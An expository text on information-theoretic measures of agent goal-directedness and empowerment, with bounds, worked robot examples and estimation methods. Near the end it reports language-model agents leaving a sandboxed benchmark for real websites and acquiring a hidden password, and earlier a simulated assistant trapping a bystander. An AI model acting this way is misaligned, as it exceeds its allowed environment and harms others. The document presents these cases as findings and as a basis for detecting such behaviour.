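Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity can't be clearly interpreted as an ability to achieve goals. Their alternative starts from a list of possible goals and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one if they pursued it. It then raises each probability to an exponent that favours reliable success, adds the results and takes the logarithm of the sum. On the toggle board with open doors, all four probabilities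 are 1, so the person's power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and adding switches doesn't change it. The assistant doesn't have to know which goal the person has, but someone has to supply the list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them.

### Effects on other people

Even if an assistant measures one person's empowerment well, increasing it can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user and compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its value when the assistant acted at random. They tested 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

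| The assistant can | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked narrow passages with boxes, and one stayed on the bystander's goal. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never let it out because that would not have helped the user.

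The bystander lost empowerment less often with the empowerment-maximising assistant than with the goal-inferring one in all four conditions, although the difference was statistically significant only where the assistant could move any box. The harm therefore comes from serving one person in a shared space, not specifically from maximising empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

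They also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give each person, and the assistant has to know what actions every bystander can take.

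## Why information about the goal is not the same as reaching it

Suppose a robot in the hub always goes to the room one place clockwise from the one the operator names. It goes east for "north", south for "east", and so on. Anyone who finds it in the east room can infer that the command was "north", so its goal information is 2 bits, the same as the obedient robot's, even though its success rate is zero.

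### Swapping the goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that a swap of this kind never changes goal information if all goals are equally likely. Let σ be any rearrangement of the N goals, and suppose a second robot treats goal g just as the first would treat goal σ(g):

p_σ(s'|g,s) = p(s'|σ(g),s).

Goal information is H(S'|s) − H(S'|G,s). When the N goals are equally likely, the first term is the entropy of the average of the N outcome distributions, one for each goal, and the second term is the average of their entropies. Rearranging the distributions among the goals changes neither term, so both robots have the same goal information.

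The success rate can change completely while the goal information stays the same. In their example, an interface has two goals and delivers the right outcome 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it ends in a failure state that is the same for both goals. The outcome identifies the goal except when the interface fails, so the goal information is 0.9 bits. Swapping the outputs for the two goals leaves the goal information at 0.9 bits but reduces the success rate from 90% to zero. Any guaranteed success rate calculated from goal information alone would be the same for both interfaces, so it could only be zero.

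The proof needs equal probabilities because it swaps commands. The robot that walks to room A or takes the faulty lift to room B has 0.322 bits of goal information when the operator names room A 60% of the time. If the robot swaps the two commands, it takes the lift 60% of the time instead of 40%, and its goal information falls to h(0.3) − 0.6 ≈ 0.281 bits. But swapping the outcomes instead of the commands preserves goal information under any prior, because it only renames the rooms. The clockwise robot is the obedient robot with the rooms renamed, so the two have equal goal information even under an unequal prior.

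Designers of user interfaces have the same problem. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) point out in *First Contact* that randomly rearranging the keys of a keyboard preserves the information between the user's key presses and the next state of the screen, since each key still produces one character. They wanted to score interfaces without knowing what the user was trying to do, so they couldn't count successes. Instead they added a second term, the information that the current state carries about the user's next command. This term is low if the user's commands are erratic, and Reddy and colleagues assume that confusing interfaces make people's commands more erratic.

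They tested the combined score on 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games. Its average rank correlation with performance was 0.43, and in each of the five domains the interface with the highest score also performed best. But the method relies on the user being confused. Someone who had memorized a scrambled keyboard would use it without hesitation, so the scrambling would not affect the score.

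When an agent invents the labels for its skills, swapping the outcomes of two labels does no harm, because no label has a correct outcome. A swap matters when someone else sets the goal. Some training methods prevent swaps by using a fixed decoder that matches each goal to the state it specifies.

### From success to information

A high success rate guarantees information about the goal, as long as no outcome satisfies more than one goal. Suppose an observer always guesses that the operator named the room the robot is in. The guess is right exactly when the robot succeeds, so it is right with probability p, the success rate.

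The observer's remaining uncertainty about the command has two parts. One is whether the guess is right, which is worth at most h(p) bits. The other is which command it was if the guess is wrong. That happens in a fraction 1 − p of episodes and leaves N − 1 candidates, so it adds at most (1 − p) log₂(N − 1) bits. Therefore

H(G|S',s) ≤ h(p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1).

This is *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory. With equally likely goals, subtracting both sides from log₂ N gives a floor on goal information:

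I(G;S'|s) ≥ log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1).

For four goals and a success rate of 70%, the floor is 2 − 0.881 − 0.476 ≈ 0.64 bits. The robot that reaches the named room 70% of the time and each other room 10% of the time is exactly at this floor. Its errors are the least informative possible, because a wrong arrival is equally likely to come from any of the other three commands. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* presents the inequality as a maximum that some pair of variables always attains when the error rate is no higher than that of a random guess. In that range, the success rate alone therefore cannot give a higher floor.

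An observer can learn more about the goal from errors that follow a pattern. The robot with the steering fault, which goes through the named door half the time and the next door clockwise otherwise, has a success rate of 50% and 1 bit of goal information. A robot with the same success rate whose errors are spread evenly over the other three rooms has only 0.21 bits. Neuroscientists see the same effect when they work out an animal's location from the activity of its brain cells. Stella, Cerasti and Treves (2013), in *Unveiling the metric structure of internal representations of space*, note that the amount of information can vary for a given percentage of correct guesses, depending on how the errors are distributed among the wrong locations.

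### The ceiling for consistent policies

The success rate also sets an upper limit on goal information, but only for some policies. Modirshanechi and colleagues take this limit from a reverse Fano inequality, which Rioul (2023) derives in *The Interplay between Error, Total Variation, Alpha-Entropy and Guessing*.

Consider an observer who finds the robot in a particular room and makes the best possible guess about the command. Let m be the probability that this guess is right. If m is at least 1/2, the observer is least uncertain when the remaining probability all falls on one other command. The uncertainty is then h(m), which is at least 2(1 − m) bits, with equality only when m is 1/2 or 1. (If m is below 1/2, the uncertainty is always more than 2(1 − m).) Averaging over rooms gives a minimum equivocation of twice the observer's error rate. If the best guess is always the room the robot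 is in, that error rate is 1 − p, and so

I(G;S'|s) ≤ log₂ N − 2(1 − p).

With four goals and a success rate of 70%, the ceiling is 1.4 bits. The formula holds for any success rate, but Modirshanechi and colleagues give a tighter ceiling for rates below 50%.

| Success rate, four goals | Floor (bits) | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.8 |
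| 100% | 2 | 2 |

A robot with a success rate of 50% or more meets the ceiling only if each room it reaches either identifies the command or narrows it to two equally likely commands. The robot with the steering fault meets the ceiling because every room leaves two equally likely commands. A robot that obeys three commands but goes north when it hears "east" also meets it, with a success rate of 75% and 1.5 bits of goal information. At a success rate of exactly 70%, no robot with four commands and four rooms quite reaches the ceiling of 1.4 bits. For example, if the robot that goes north for "east" also goes west in 20% of the episodes when it hears "south", its success rate is 70% and its goal information is about 1.3 bits.

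The clockwise robot breaks the ceiling because the room it is in is the worst possible guess about its command. To exclude such cases, Modirshanechi and colleagues define a *consistent* policy as one that does at least as well at each goal when commanded to pursue it as when commanded to pursue any other:

J(g|g) ≥ J(g|g') for all goals g and g',

where J(g|g') is the agent's performance at goal g when its command is g'. In the hub, this is the probability of reaching room g under command g'. The clockwise robot always reaches the east room when the command is "north" and never when it is "east", so it isn't consistent.

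If a policy is consistent and the goals are equally likely, an observer's best guess at the goal is the room the robot is in. The ceiling then applies, and goal information guarantees some success. For example, a consistent policy with four goals and 1.4 bits of goal information must have a success rate between 70% and about 91%. This doesn't contradict the result about swapped goals, because consistency depends on which goal belongs to which outcome.

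Modirshanechi and colleagues also show that a designer can turn any fixed set of behaviours into a consistent policy by picking, for each start state and goal, the behaviour that does best at that goal. For the clockwise robot, this means relabelling the operator's four buttons. But the designer has to know how well each behaviour does at each goal, which can't be determined from goal information alone.

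With unequal priors, the ceiling requires a stronger condition. If the operator says "north" three times as often as "east", the robot must be at least three times as likely to reach the east room when told "east" as when told "north". Otherwise, an observer who finds the robot there should guess "north", because that command is more common.

### Goal sensitivity

A success rate can also mislead. The robot that always goes north succeeds in 25% of trials with equally likely commands, and in 50% if the operator says "north" half the time. To remove successes that don't depend on the command, Modirshanechi and colleagues define *goal sensitivity*. This is how much better the agent does at a goal when commanded to pursue it than when commanded to pursue a randomly drawn one:

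C(s) = Σ p(g) p(g') [J(g|g) − J(g|g')],

where the sum runs over all pairs of goals. The robot that always goes north has a goal sensitivity of zero under any prior, because J(g|g) and J(g|g') are always the same.

| Robot, four equally likely commands | Success rate | Goal sensitivity | Goal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 100% | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| Obeys, but goes north for "east" | 75% | 0.5 | 1.5 bits |
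| Right 70% of the time, errors spread evenly | 70% | 0.45 | 0.64 bits |
| Always goes north | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Picks any room except the named one | 0% | −0.25 | 0.42 bits |
| Always goes one room clockwise | 0% | −0.25 | 2 bits |

In every row, the success rate exceeds goal sensitivity by 0.25. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that this holds generally for N equally likely goals, if success means being at the goal when the tester records the state:

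J(s) = C(s) + 1/N,

where J(s) is the average performance over all goals. The reason is that the agent can be in only one state at a time. For any single command, the probabilities of ending in each of the N states add up to 1, so the average probability of reaching a randomly drawn goal is 1/N, whatever the agent does. Goal sensitivity subtracts the same constant from every policy, so the policy with the highest goal sensitivity also has the highest success rate.

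The theorem assumes that every possible state is also a goal. If the commands name only the four rooms, the hub is not a goal, and a robot that never leaves it has a success rate and a goal sensitivity of zero. With unequal priors, the equation becomes a range, in which performance exceeds goal sensitivity by at least the probability of the rarest goal and at most that of the most common one. If the operator says "north" half the time, the robot that always goes north reaches the upper end of this range.

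In deterministic environments, the highest goal sensitivity that any policy can achieve, C*(s), also determines empowerment. For being at the goal after exactly K steps,

E(s) = log₂(1 + N C*(s)).

With four working doors, C* is 0.75 and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the east door leads to the north room, C* falls to 0.5 and empowerment to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Both quantities are maxima, so the relation between them doesn't imply that a particular agent with a lot of goal information succeeds.

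### Three meanings of reaching a goal

When the robot makes only one move, there is only one way to define reaching the named room. Over several moves, Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish three definitions:

- Under *exact timing*, the agent succeeds if it is at the goal at step K, and other visits don't count.
- With a *persistent goal*, the agent earns a reward of 1 − γ at every step it spends at the goal, and γ discounts later rewards.
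- With an *opportunity window*, the agent earns one reward when it first reaches the goal, provided that it does so within K steps. The reward is γ^(t−1) if it arrives at step t.

In the river example, an agent can risk a jump or take a slower but reliable bridge, and each definition favours a different route. The scores below assume that K = 2, γ = 0.5, and the agent stays across once it arrives.

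| Route | Exact timing | Persistent goal | Opportunity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Take the bridge | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

With an opportunity window, the jump more likely to succeed comes a step later, so discounting halves its score from 0.10 to 0.05. The bridge takes too long for exact timing and for the window, but with a persistent goal it is the best route because it never fails, even though discounting reduces its score to γ² = 0.25. If the two jumps succeed with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, the best route is different in each of the three cases whenever γ is greater than both √ε₁ and ε₂ but less than ε₁/ε₂. In this example, γ can be anywhere between about 0.28 and 0.8.

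The definitions agree in many ordinary cases. In a deterministic environment, a policy that always takes the shortest path is best for both a persistent goal and an opportunity window. If the agent can wait anywhere and the window has no discount, a policy that maximizes the chance of reaching the goal in time and then waits there is also best for exact timing.

The matching outcome variable is the state at step K for exact timing, or the state at a discounted random time for a persistent goal. In either case, the agent's score is the probability that the recorded state is the goal, so the floor, the ceiling and the equation J = C + 1/N all apply with this score as the success rate.

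With an opportunity window, high performance no longer guarantees goal information, because one route can pass through several goals. Suppose a robot tours all four rooms in the same order whatever the operator says, and the window is long enough for the whole tour. Without a discount, its success rate is 100%, but its goal sensitivity and goal information are both zero.

The policy with the highest goal sensitivity may also no longer be the best one. Suppose a robot always reaches the north, east and south rooms when told to, but the direct path to the west room works only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it stuck in the hub. It can also go through the south room, which always gets it to the west room. If the window is long enough for either route and there is no discount, this detour raises the success rate from 95% to 100%. But it lowers goal sensitivity from about 0.71 to 0.69, because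 the robot now also visits the south room when its goal is the west room.

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove a weaker relation for opportunity windows: with equally likely goals, performance is at least N/(N − 1) times goal sensitivity. The matching outcome variable is a list F with one entry per state. The entry is γ^(t−1) if the agent first reaches that state at step t within the window, and zero if it doesn't reach it in time. For this variable,

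I(G;F|s) ≥ 2 C(s)² nats.

This lower bound comes without a general upper bound. For the robot that goes straight to the named room and stays there, C is 0.75 and the lower bound is 1.125 nats, or about 1.62 bits, while the actual goal information is 2 bits.

### Goals that overlap

The robot on the tour satisfies all four goals in a single episode, so an observer can't use its success to guess the command. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a floor that also covers such cases. It compares the success rate P with the chance rate Q, which is the probability that the outcome satisfies a goal drawn at random, independently of the command. With equally likely goals, Q is the average number of goals that an outcome satisfies, divided by N. The floor is

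I(G;S'|s) ≥ d(P‖Q) = P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)],

where S' has to record enough to determine which goals the agent satisfied. The right-hand side is the *relative entropy*, or KL divergence, between two yes-or-no variables, one with probability P of "yes" and the other with probability Q.

The proof uses the fact that goal information, like any mutual information, is a relative entropy. Here it is the relative entropy between the actual distribution of goal–outcome pairs and the distribution that would result from shuffling the goals among the episodes. If each pair is reduced to whether the outcome satisfies the goal, the answer is "yes" with probability P for the actual pairs and Q for the shuffled pairs. Applying the same reduction to both distributions can't increase their relative entropy, so goal information is at least d(P‖Q).

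In the four rooms, each outcome satisfies one goal out of four, so Q is 0.25. For the robot that is right 70% of the time,

d(0.7‖0.25) = 0.7 log₂ 2.8 + 0.3 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.64 bits,

which is the same as the floor from Fano's inequality. For the robot on the tour, P and Q are both 1 and the floor is zero.

Suppose the goals overlap, so that the operator's four commands are "north or east", "east or south", "south or west" and "west or north". Each room now satisfies two commands, so Q is 0.5, and a robot that always succeeds has at least d(1‖0.5) = 1 bit of goal information. A robot that tosses a coin between the two permitted rooms has exactly 1 bit. One that always goes to the first room in the command has 2 bits. The floor can be well below the actual value because it reflects only whether the outcome satisfies the goal, not the route, the timing or anything else about the outcome.

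The floor is also positive for an agent that avoids its goal. If the robot never goes to the named room, P is zero and Q is still 0.25, so its goal information is at least log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. A robot that picks one of the other three rooms at random has exactly this amount, while the clockwise robot has 2 bits. The floor is zero only when the success rate equals the chance rate, and it rises as the success rate moves away from chance in either direction.

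The sign of P − Q shows whether the agent moves toward its goals or away from them. Q is the agent's average success at a goal unrelated to its command, so P − Q equals goal sensitivity when performance is the undiscounted probability of satisfying the goal. A tester can estimate P and Q from recorded episodes and use them to calculate both this difference and a lower bound on goal information.

### Individual power

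The measure of power that Heitzig and Potham propose for people assisted by an AI system also works for any goal-conditioned agent. The agent's *capability* C_g is the probability that it would reach goal g if it pursued it, with a discount for delay. *Individual power* is then

log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. An agent that can reach any of k goals with certainty and without delay has a power of log₂ k bits.

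They derive this form from a list of requirements. For instance, power should not depend on the names of the goals, and the combined power of two independent situations should be the sum of their separate powers. Adding a goal that the agent can't reach should not change its power. If the operator adds the impossible command "cellar" and uses all five commands equally often, the obedient robot's success rate drops from 100% to 80%, but its individual power is still 2 bits.

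Another requirement, that reliable success should count for more than uncertain success, forces ζ to be greater than 1. Suppose a person can reach either of two rooms with certainty. Their power is 1 bit. Now suppose they can only choose between two coin tosses, one deciding between the north and east rooms and the other between the south and west rooms. Their capability for each of the four rooms is then 1/2. With ζ = 1, the sum is 2 and their power is still 1 bit. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, the sum is 1 and their power drops to zero.

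The clockwise robot has no capability for any of its four goals, so its individual power is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham avoid this value by requiring the current state to always satisfy at least one possible goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use individual power to calculate a floor on goal information when the goals don't overlap. Discounting and an exponent ζ above 1 can only lower a capability, so an agent with individual power I and N equally likely goals has a success rate of at least 2^I/N. Fano's inequality converts this rate into a floor in bits, provided the rate is at least 1/N. For the robot that is right 70% of the time, individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂ 2.8 ≈ 1.49 bits, which recovers the 70% success rate and the floor of 0.64 bits. With ζ = 2, which expresses a stronger preference for reliability, its power is 0.97 bits, so the guaranteed success rate falls to 49% and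 the floor to 0.19 bits.

In the 50,000 random one-step situations, individual power averaged 1.23 bits with ζ = 1. The resulting floor averaged 0.27 bits, a little over half of the 0.50 bits of goal information. In 41.8% of the 50-state environments, the state with the highest floor also had the most goal information. On average, that state was at the 96.4th percentile for goal information, so the floor identifies states with a lot of goal information fairly well, even though it underestimates the amount.

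Individual power is not a lower bound on goal information. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment, the upper bound on goal information, in a one-step situation where every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the agent always takes the best action. Individual power has the advantage of depending on which outcome satisfies which goal, so swapping the outcomes changes it.

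### Reporting success alongside information

A tester should report goal information together with the success rate, because the two together help identify the fault. If a robot has 2 bits of goal information but never succeeds, relabelling the operator's buttons fixes it completely. A robot that never leaves the hub also never succeeds, but its goal information is zero and no relabelling will help.

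Neither mutual information nor the success rate can replace the other. *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* describes an experiment with simulated confusion tables, which show how often a classifier assigns each true category to each label. Tables with very different accuracies often had similar entropies, especially at low accuracies. A table of commands and rooms has the same structure, with the success rate corresponding to accuracy.

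Two agents can have the same success rate and goal information but fail in different ways. The robot with the bad microphone, which only ever goes north or south, has a success rate of 50% and 1 bit of goal information, and so does the robot with the steering fault. But the first robot never reaches the east or west room, while the second reaches every named room half the time, so they need different repairs. When there are few enough goals, the tester should therefore publish the full table of outcomes for each command, together with the goal prior. Readers can then calculate the success rate, goal sensitivity and goal information themselves, and see which goals the agent fails to reach.

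## Estimating both quantities from episodes

The calculations so far used the robot's true probabilities, but a real tester has to estimate them from a limited number of episodes. Simple counting tends to overestimate goal information, while the usual methods for large state spaces underestimate it. An overestimate can make goal information appear to exceed empowerment, its upper bound.

### Counting episodes

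Suppose the operator tests the robot that reaches the named room 70% of the time, but doesn't know that figure. Before each episode, the operator returns the robot to the hub and draws one of the four commands at random. The table shows a possible result after 100 episodes, in which each command happened to come up 25 times.

| Commanded room | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 18 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
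| East | 2 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| South | 3 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| West | 1 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

The *plug-in estimate* treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. The room has an entropy of 2.00 bits overall and 1.30 bits once the command is known, so the estimate is 0.70 bits, compared with a true value of 0.64 bits.

Plug-in estimates are usually too high on average. Even a robot that picks its door at random will visit some rooms more often under one command than under another, and the formula counts these accidents as information. For N goals, M outcomes and n episodes, the average excess is about

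(N − 1)(M − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits.

Estimates of goal information are too high on average because of errors in the entropies used to calculate them. Chance makes observed frequencies more uneven than the true probabilities, so an entropy calculated from n observations is on average too low by about (k − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, where k is the number of possible values. Goal information equals H(G) + H(S'|s) − H(G,S'|s). The pair (G, S') has NM possible values, so the joint entropy is underestimated the most. Because it is subtracted, the net error is upward and proportional to (NM − 1) − (N − 1) − (M − 1) = (N − 1)(M − 1).

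For four commands, four rooms and 100 episodes, the excess is about 0.065 bits. Subtracting it gives 0.64 bits, almost exactly the true value. The match is partly luck, since the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13 bits. Ten times as many episodes would reduce the excess tenfold but the standard error only about threefold.

The formula assumes that the robot could end up in any room after any command. A robot that always obeys produces only four of the sixteen combinations of command and room, and its plug-in estimate has no upward bias, so subtracting 0.065 bits would wrongly lower a perfect score. The tester should therefore count only the combinations that can occur, although it may not be obvious which those are.

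To find out whether there is any goal information at all, the tester can randomly reassign the 100 recorded commands among the 100 episodes, recalculate the estimate, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. This shuffling keeps the number of times each command and each room occurred but breaks any connection between them. In this example, the shuffled estimates average about 0.065 bits and exceed 0.12 bits only about 5% of the time, so chance can't plausibly explain the original estimate of 0.70 bits. If the episodes begin in different states, the tester should shuffle commands only among episodes with the same start. Otherwise, a link between goals and starting states could look like an effect of the agent's behaviour.

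Counting becomes impractical for larger tables. With 50 goals, 50 outcomes and 1,000 episodes, the formula gives a bias of about 1.7 bits, but it is no longer accurate because most of the table's 2,500 cells are empty. If an agent ends up in one of the 50 states at random, whatever its goal, the goal information is zero, but the plug-in estimate averages about 1.6 bits. Reducing the bias to 0.05 bits would take about 35,000 episodes. If the outcomes are camera images, every outcome may be unique, in which case the plug-in estimate equals the entropy of the recorded goals however the agent behaves.

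### Training a decoder

In large state spaces, a tester can train a decoder, usually a neural network, that takes an outcome and gives a probability q(g|s') for every goal. Goal information can be written as

I(G;S'|s) = H(G) + E[log₂ p(G|S',s)],

where p(g|s',s) is the correct probability of goal g after outcome s', and E is the average over episodes. The tester doesn't know p and uses q instead. The resulting error is

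E[log₂ p(G|S',s)] − E[log₂ q(G|S')] = E[KL(p ‖ q)],

the average KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the decoder's. Since it can't be negative,

I(G;S'|s) ≥ H(G) + E[log₂ q(G|S')].

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this lower bound in 2003. It suits goal information because the tester chose the goal prior and so knows H(G). The other term is an average over episodes, and estimating it requires neither a table nor the transition probabilities.

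The bound depends on how well the decoder's confidence matches its accuracy. In the hub, each of the following decoders guesses the command that matches the robot's room and is right 70% of the time.

| Probability for the matching command | Probability for each other command | Lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The first decoder uses the correct probabilities, so its bound is exact. The last one assigns so much probability to its wrong guesses that its bound, though still valid, is useless. A low score can therefore mean that the agent ignores its goals or that the decoder is poor.

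The tester has to calculate the bound from episodes outside the decoder's training set. A large decoder can memorise which goal went with which outcome, so the bound calculated from the training episodes can reach H(G) even if the agent ignores its goals.

A simpler decoder can use only information about which goals the outcome satisfies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the best such decoder gives exactly their lower bound based on the success rate and the chance rate.

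### Contrastive estimates

A decoder has to spread its probability over every possible goal. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), which compares several lower bounds, lists this as a requirement of Barber and Agakov's method. It is hard to meet when the goals are images or sentences. A *contrastive* estimate compares only the goals from a batch of K episodes. The tester trains a function f(g,s') that should give a high score when the goal and outcome come from the same episode. The estimate, which researchers call InfoNCE, is the average of

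log₂ [ exp f(gᵢ,s'ᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σ exp f(gⱼ,s'ᵢ) ) ],

where i is one of the K episodes and the sum runs over all K goals in the batch.

On average, this is also a lower bound on goal information, but it can never exceed log₂ K, because the numerator is one of the K terms in the sum. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), which applies the method to physics, notes that the estimate is loose when K is too small for the amount of information. With 256 goals per batch, the estimate is at most 8 bits, and reaching 20 bits would require more than a million goals per batch.

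The estimate can be too low even when the cap is high enough. The obedient robot has 2 bits of goal information, and with K = 4 the cap is also log₂ 4 = 2 bits. But four randomly drawn commands usually include duplicates, which no scoring function can tell apart, so the estimate averages at most 1.32 bits. With K = 256, the average can reach 1.99 bits.

### What a sample can certify

The cap of log₂ K applies only to contrastive estimates, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit for every method. They consider procedures that turn n samples of two variables, X and Y, into a lower bound that holds with 99% probability whatever the distribution. With at least 50 samples, any such procedure will, with 96% probability, return no more than

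2 ln n + 5 nats.

For 1,000 samples, this is about 27 bits, and for a million it is about 47.

The proof relies on mutual information never exceeding the entropy of X, so a large lower bound on the information is also a large lower bound on the entropy. If X has far more than n² equally likely values, a sample of n will probably contain no repeats. It will then look the same as a sample from a distribution with vastly more values, so nobody can tell from it how large the entropy is.

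The limit doesn't apply in this form when a tester draws the goals, because the tester knows their entropy. Suppose each goal is a random 100-bit string that the agent must write to a file. If a decoder recovers the correct string in all of 10,000 fresh episodes, its error rate is almost certainly below 0.1%, and Fano's inequality then guarantees at least 99.8 bits of goal information. If the prior were unknown, no procedure could reliably certify more than about 34 bits from the same number of samples. The limit therefore matters more to someone studying the logs of a deployed system, whose users choose their own goals.

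McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that MINE, a popular neural estimator, avoids this kind of limit. They suggest training one model to predict X and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's entropy estimate from the first's. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. But if X is the goal and its entropy is known, only the second model is needed, and the result is the decoder bound.

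Newer estimators have improved on older ones but not replaced them. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) found that neural estimators are reliable when a few hidden variables account for the relationship between the two measured quantities, even if the data have many dimensions. On artificial data with 500 dimensions, as few as 256 samples were enough. A test of goal-directedness may meet this condition, for example if the goal is a position and the outcome is a camera image showing where the robot is.

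*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) compared many estimators and found none that worked in every setting. Neural estimators needed many samples and often did better when the researchers compressed the data first. For small samples with few dimensions and little information, an older method that needs little computation and uses the distances between neighbouring data points worked best. A tester who knows which variables the goals concern can compress the outcome by recording only those variables. Compression can't increase the true goal information, so a lower bound for the compressed outcome also holds for the full outcome.

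### Estimating empowerment

Empowerment is harder to estimate than goal information because it also requires a search for the best way of acting. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state that the computation needed for the exact Blahut–Arimoto method is proportional to NᴷS², where N here is the number of actions, K the horizon and S the number of states. If each state is a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels, there are up to 2⁴⁰⁰ states.

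Their alternative applies Barber and Agakov's bound to actions instead of goals. One network learns to predict the agent's action sequence from its first and last states. A second learns a probability for each sequence, giving more weight to those the first can easily identify. Training alternates between the two, so the estimate improves as the first network becomes more accurate and as the action sequences become easier to distinguish. To save time, a third network learns to predict the resulting estimate directly from each state.

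Mohamed and Rezende tested the method in simulated rooms with at most 400 locations, where they could also calculate empowerment exactly. The agent had five actions and a horizon of five steps. In an environment with two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values but an R² of 0.90, which suggests that they ranked the locations correctly but were somewhat inaccurate in size. An agent can use such estimates to find the location with the most empowerment, but they are not accurate enough for a tester who needs an upper bound in bits.

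For machines with continuous movements, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, use an approximation that assumes small actions. A small push then changes the later state roughly in proportion to its size, and the system becomes a linear channel with Gaussian noise. Its capacity is

½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢσᵢ) bits,

where ρᵢ measures how strongly the system responds in direction i relative to the noise, and σᵢ is the energy that the agent spends in that direction. The energies add up to a fixed budget, and the capacity is the value for the best division. Suppose the budget is 1 and the responses in two directions are 3 and 0.5. The agent should then spend everything on the first direction, which gives ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. This method can balance a simulated pendulum, but its accuracy as a ceiling depends on how well the linear approximation fits.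 Tiomkin and colleagues note that no efficient method is known for systems in general.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents receive their observations as text, which makes counting even less practical because the same situation can be described in many ways. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed EELMA to estimate the effective empowerment of such agents. They define this as the information that a single action, under the agent's usual policy, carries about the state at a random future time, with later times discounted.

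EELMA first converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then trains two contrastive scores. One predicts the future observation from the current observation alone, and the other also uses the action. The estimate is the average difference between the scores, which measures how much the action helps the prediction. Both scores come from lower bounds, but the estimate can be too high or too low because it is the difference between them.

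Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid with movable boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the values directly. The rank correlations between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculations were between 0.80 and 0.94. They then had a language model reword the observations. In the grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting, because counting treats every new wording as a new state.

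They also compared the estimates with performance for agents based on different models. When agents had to act without reasoning step by step, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of real websites. Effective empowerment and performance had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four groups of tasks. They found no clear relation on the fourth group, which involved shopping. Across all 16 combinations of models and task groups, the correlation was only 0.39.

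Some of the exceptions came from influence unrelated to the task. Qwen2.5-32B had higher effective empowerment on the Reddit tasks than its performance would suggest. In 40% of these episodes, it left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit, which increased the variety of pages it reached. Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on a customer-service benchmark. On its airline tasks, where the models succeeded 28% to 34% of the time, larger models had higher effective empowerment and performed better. On its retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, smaller models had higher effective empowerment because they invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages.

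In a further experiment, an agent had to find a hidden password before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in during 137 of 182 episodes. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative score is an estimation error, since the true quantity can't be below zero. Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in this score to detect when an agent gains access to more resources, without listing the dangerous actions in advance.

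Even an accurate EELMA score is not an upper bound on goal information, because it measures what the agent does under its own policy rather than the most it could do. It also considers one action at a time, while information about the goal can build up over several actions.

### Comparing the two estimates

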